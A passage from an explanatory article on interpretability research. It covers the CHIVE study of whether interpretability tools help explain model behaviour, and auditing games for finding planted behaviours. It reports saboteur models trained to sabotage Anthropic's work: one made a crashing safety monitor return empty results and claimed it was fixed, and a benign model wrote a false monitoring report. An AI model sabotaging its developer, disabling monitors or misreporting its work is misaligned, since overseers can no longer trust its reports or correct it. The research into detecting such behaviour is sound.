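Opus also gained nothing from the tools on a second target, the smaller Qwen3 8B, whether or not that model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

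Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation here than on AuditBench. The researchers varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call, and the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They improved the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. Neither effort produced any uplift. Some other way of using the tools might still work, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

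### Why the readings did not help

The researchers examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, to see what information the predictor had. Opus 4.8 read every description the predictor had requested and found an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour for 3 of the 479 claims (0.6%). The share rose only to 1.2% when Opus 4.8 read the descriptions of every token in the transcripts, so poor choice of tokens was not the reason.

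The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but did not connect them. For the animation code, a description might mention a maximum and a minimum at one token and a range of numbers at another, but the predictor would still have to guess whether the names caused the error, which it could do from the transcript alone. The SAE readings on Pando had the same weakness.

Looser hints were more common. A judge blind to the labels found at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so almost all of the information in them was already in the transcript.

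The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The autoencoder changed the predictor's yes-or-no verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually towards "the edit does not matter". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for a net loss of about 2 points (own calculation). The predictor seems to answer that there is no cause when the descriptions show no sign of one. This is a poor inference because the descriptions almost never state causes.

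Some individual readings were useful. In one case, Gemma explained an expression in a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when a decompiler (a program that reconstructs source code from a finished program) had produced it. The predictor first thought the surrounding decompiler output had prompted the mistake. It changed its mind after reading the autoencoder's descriptions, which contained the optimisation idea throughout and nothing specific to decompilers. The predictor was right to do so, since Gemma made the same mistake when it saw the expression on its own.

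Other descriptions from the autoencoder misled the predictor. When a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen the name of a celebrity. In fact, Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt. The predictor had got this right without the autoencoder.

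Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast with auditing games. Narrow training makes a planted behaviour show up as a concept that does not belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that is active before the model has said anything. An investigator can find it by looking for whatever is out of place. In ordinary use, the cause of a behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. If this is right, part of a tool's score in a game measures how well it detects traces of fine-tuning, and a tool could get better at that without getting better at explaining real models.

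### What CHIVE does not test

The predictors could read the target's internals but not change them. This restriction was necessary because the correct answer is the result of an edit, so a predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment. Steering activations, or copying them from one run into another, would come close to doing the same. But the restriction excludes the methods best suited to finding causes. The study also tested no gradient-based method, although relevance patching was the most successful white-box tool on Pando. Karvonen and colleagues say that causes may be missing from activations, in which case a tool would need to use the model's weights or trace its circuits.

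Nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. But the predictors did have room to improve. When the researchers kept only the claims for the reasoning version of Qwen on which the transcript-only predictor was unsure, that predictor's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still gave no uplift.

CHIVE also sets a different task from an audit. The predictor knows the behaviour and one candidate cause and has to judge whether the cause is real, whereas an investigator in an auditing game has to find the behaviour first. A tool that suggests where to look could help the investigator greatly without improving the CHIVE score. On AuditBench's model that was sceptical of AI regulation, for example, the SAE supplied the topic, which a CHIVE predictor already has.

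Karvonen and colleagues doubt that tools are much needed to suggest explanations once somebody has noticed a behaviour. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with natural-language autoencoders, described each without its cause, and asked two earlier Claude models for the five most likely explanations, ten times per behaviour. For every behaviour and both models, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten samples. When the behaviour was Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to answer English messages in other languages, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed the reported cause (faulty training data) first in nine of ten samples, and Opus 4.5 did in three.

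This weakens the claim that the autoencoder was needed to find that fault, because a developer could have asked a language model for suggestions and checked them against the data. But researchers who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and their choice of details may have made the answers easier to guess. The experiment also starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues agree that tools may be useful for scanning many transcripts and for working out what a fine-tuned model has learned, which is the usual task in an auditing game.

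CHIVE used natural behaviours where the games used planted ones, and its task was to test an explanation instead of finding a behaviour. Running CHIVE's prediction task on models with planted behaviours would help separate the effects of these two differences. If the tools gave uplift there, their success in the games would more likely be due to the planting than to the task.

### An audit that needed no interpretability

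The game that Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic in January 2026 most resembles a developer's own audit. It tested whether the company's checks before release would catch a model that was trying to sabotage it. All five targets came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. To make the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed that model to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its responses to real internal requests, removed the instructions and the private planning, and trained on what remained. One saboteur also trained on invented documents that gave it a motive. The two benign models were the starting model itself and a copy trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

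The audit was a lightweight version of the pre-deployment process. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, used these transcripts and Petri's reports and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". He gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur.

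The automated part alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left most of this out, and two saboteurs had average scores no higher than those of the benign models. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. In one, a model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor return empty results and reported that the monitor was fixed.

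Treutlein and colleagues describe a behavioural audit and mention no interpretability tool, so the game can't be used to estimate what such tools add. It shows that a person with transcripts can catch saboteurs that make no effort to hide. All five answers were right, so a team that also had SAEs could not have scored higher. Interpretability would have more room to help on the harder versions the researchers propose, in which the sabotage looks like honest error, the model conceals its aims, or the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

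The result also depended on the benign models. They misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and one wrote a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. If they had behaved as well as a released model, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. In other ways, the game may have been easier than a real audit. For example, the saboteurs misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, and they sometimes stated their aims when an auditor supplied the opening words.

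### The case for games

No other test is obviously as good as auditing games at showing whether interpretability helps anybody. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that solving a problem no one else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that an insight is real. A game can supply such a problem and test whether others can solve it. A tool can score well on measures that don't involve an investigator, such as the quality of feature labels, and still have no practical use, as the tool-to-agent gap shows.

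In a position paper on interpretability, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue that the field needs criteria for evaluating its methods more than it needs new methods. They propose judging an insight by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability research. The saboteur audit comes close to this standard because it ended in a judgement about release. AuditBench is further from it because an investigator can win with one correct guess in ten, which would give a developer little basis for delaying a model.

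Tests with known answers matter more because developers already use interpretability on questions whose answers nobody can check directly. Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, in which researchers used it to investigate, for instance, whether a model suspected a test without saying so. The reports include caveats about how far to trust the tools. Success on similar questions with known answers would be a reason to trust them more, and CHIVE's negative result is a reason to trust them less when they appear to explain a behaviour.

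### What a higher score would mean

A game's score also depends on more than the tool. On AuditBench, adding scaffolding to text completion and changing how the researchers trained the targets each shifted success rates by more than 20 points, several times the white-box tools' best average gain over plain chat. Scores vary with the investigator too. Given the same CHIVE claims and the same autoencoder, Opus 4.8 scored 0.808 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.654, a far larger difference than any tool made to Opus's score.

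Investigators improve every year, which is a serious problem for comparing auditing-game results over time. Suppose today's investigator finds 35% of planted behaviours with chat and 45% with an SAE, and a model released two years later finds 60% with chat and 64% with the same SAE (invented figures). The success rate with the SAE has risen by 19 points although the SAE has not changed, and its uplift over chat has fallen from 10 points to 4. Someone who reported only the success rate would credit interpretability with progress that came from general improvements in language models.

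Researchers could separate the two kinds of progress by running the old and new tools with both the old and new investigators. That requires the old investigator to remain available. Anthropic could withdraw Haiku 4.5, AuditBench's investigator, whereas researchers can keep a model with public weights indefinitely. The fall in uplift would also be a finding, since it would mean that better investigators needed the SAE less.

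The choice of behaviours is another difficulty. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that standard machine-learning techniques are better suited than interpretability to problems that researchers can easily detect from behaviour. On that view, AuditBench's flattering model is a poor test of interpretability, because any user can see the flattery. Including many such models brings every tool's average closer to the chat baseline and makes it harder to tell whether interpretability is improving on the problems that might need it.

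For now, the objections limit what we can conclude from the scores more than they undermine the games. When the same investigator uses different tools on the same targets within one game, a difference in scores is good evidence about how well those tools work on those targets. A trend in scores across several years would be much weaker evidence about progress in interpretability, and CHIVE gives reason to doubt that success on planted behaviours predicts success on natural ones.

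Developers could make the test more realistic by using faults they have already found and fixed. Anthropic knows why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language, so it could give one of those versions to investigators who had not heard of the fault, some with interpretability tools and some without. Such faults are too few to replace planted behaviours, and AI investigators trained on later data might recognise them from published accounts. But these faults arose without being planted, their causes are known, and AI agents could audit the same version many times.
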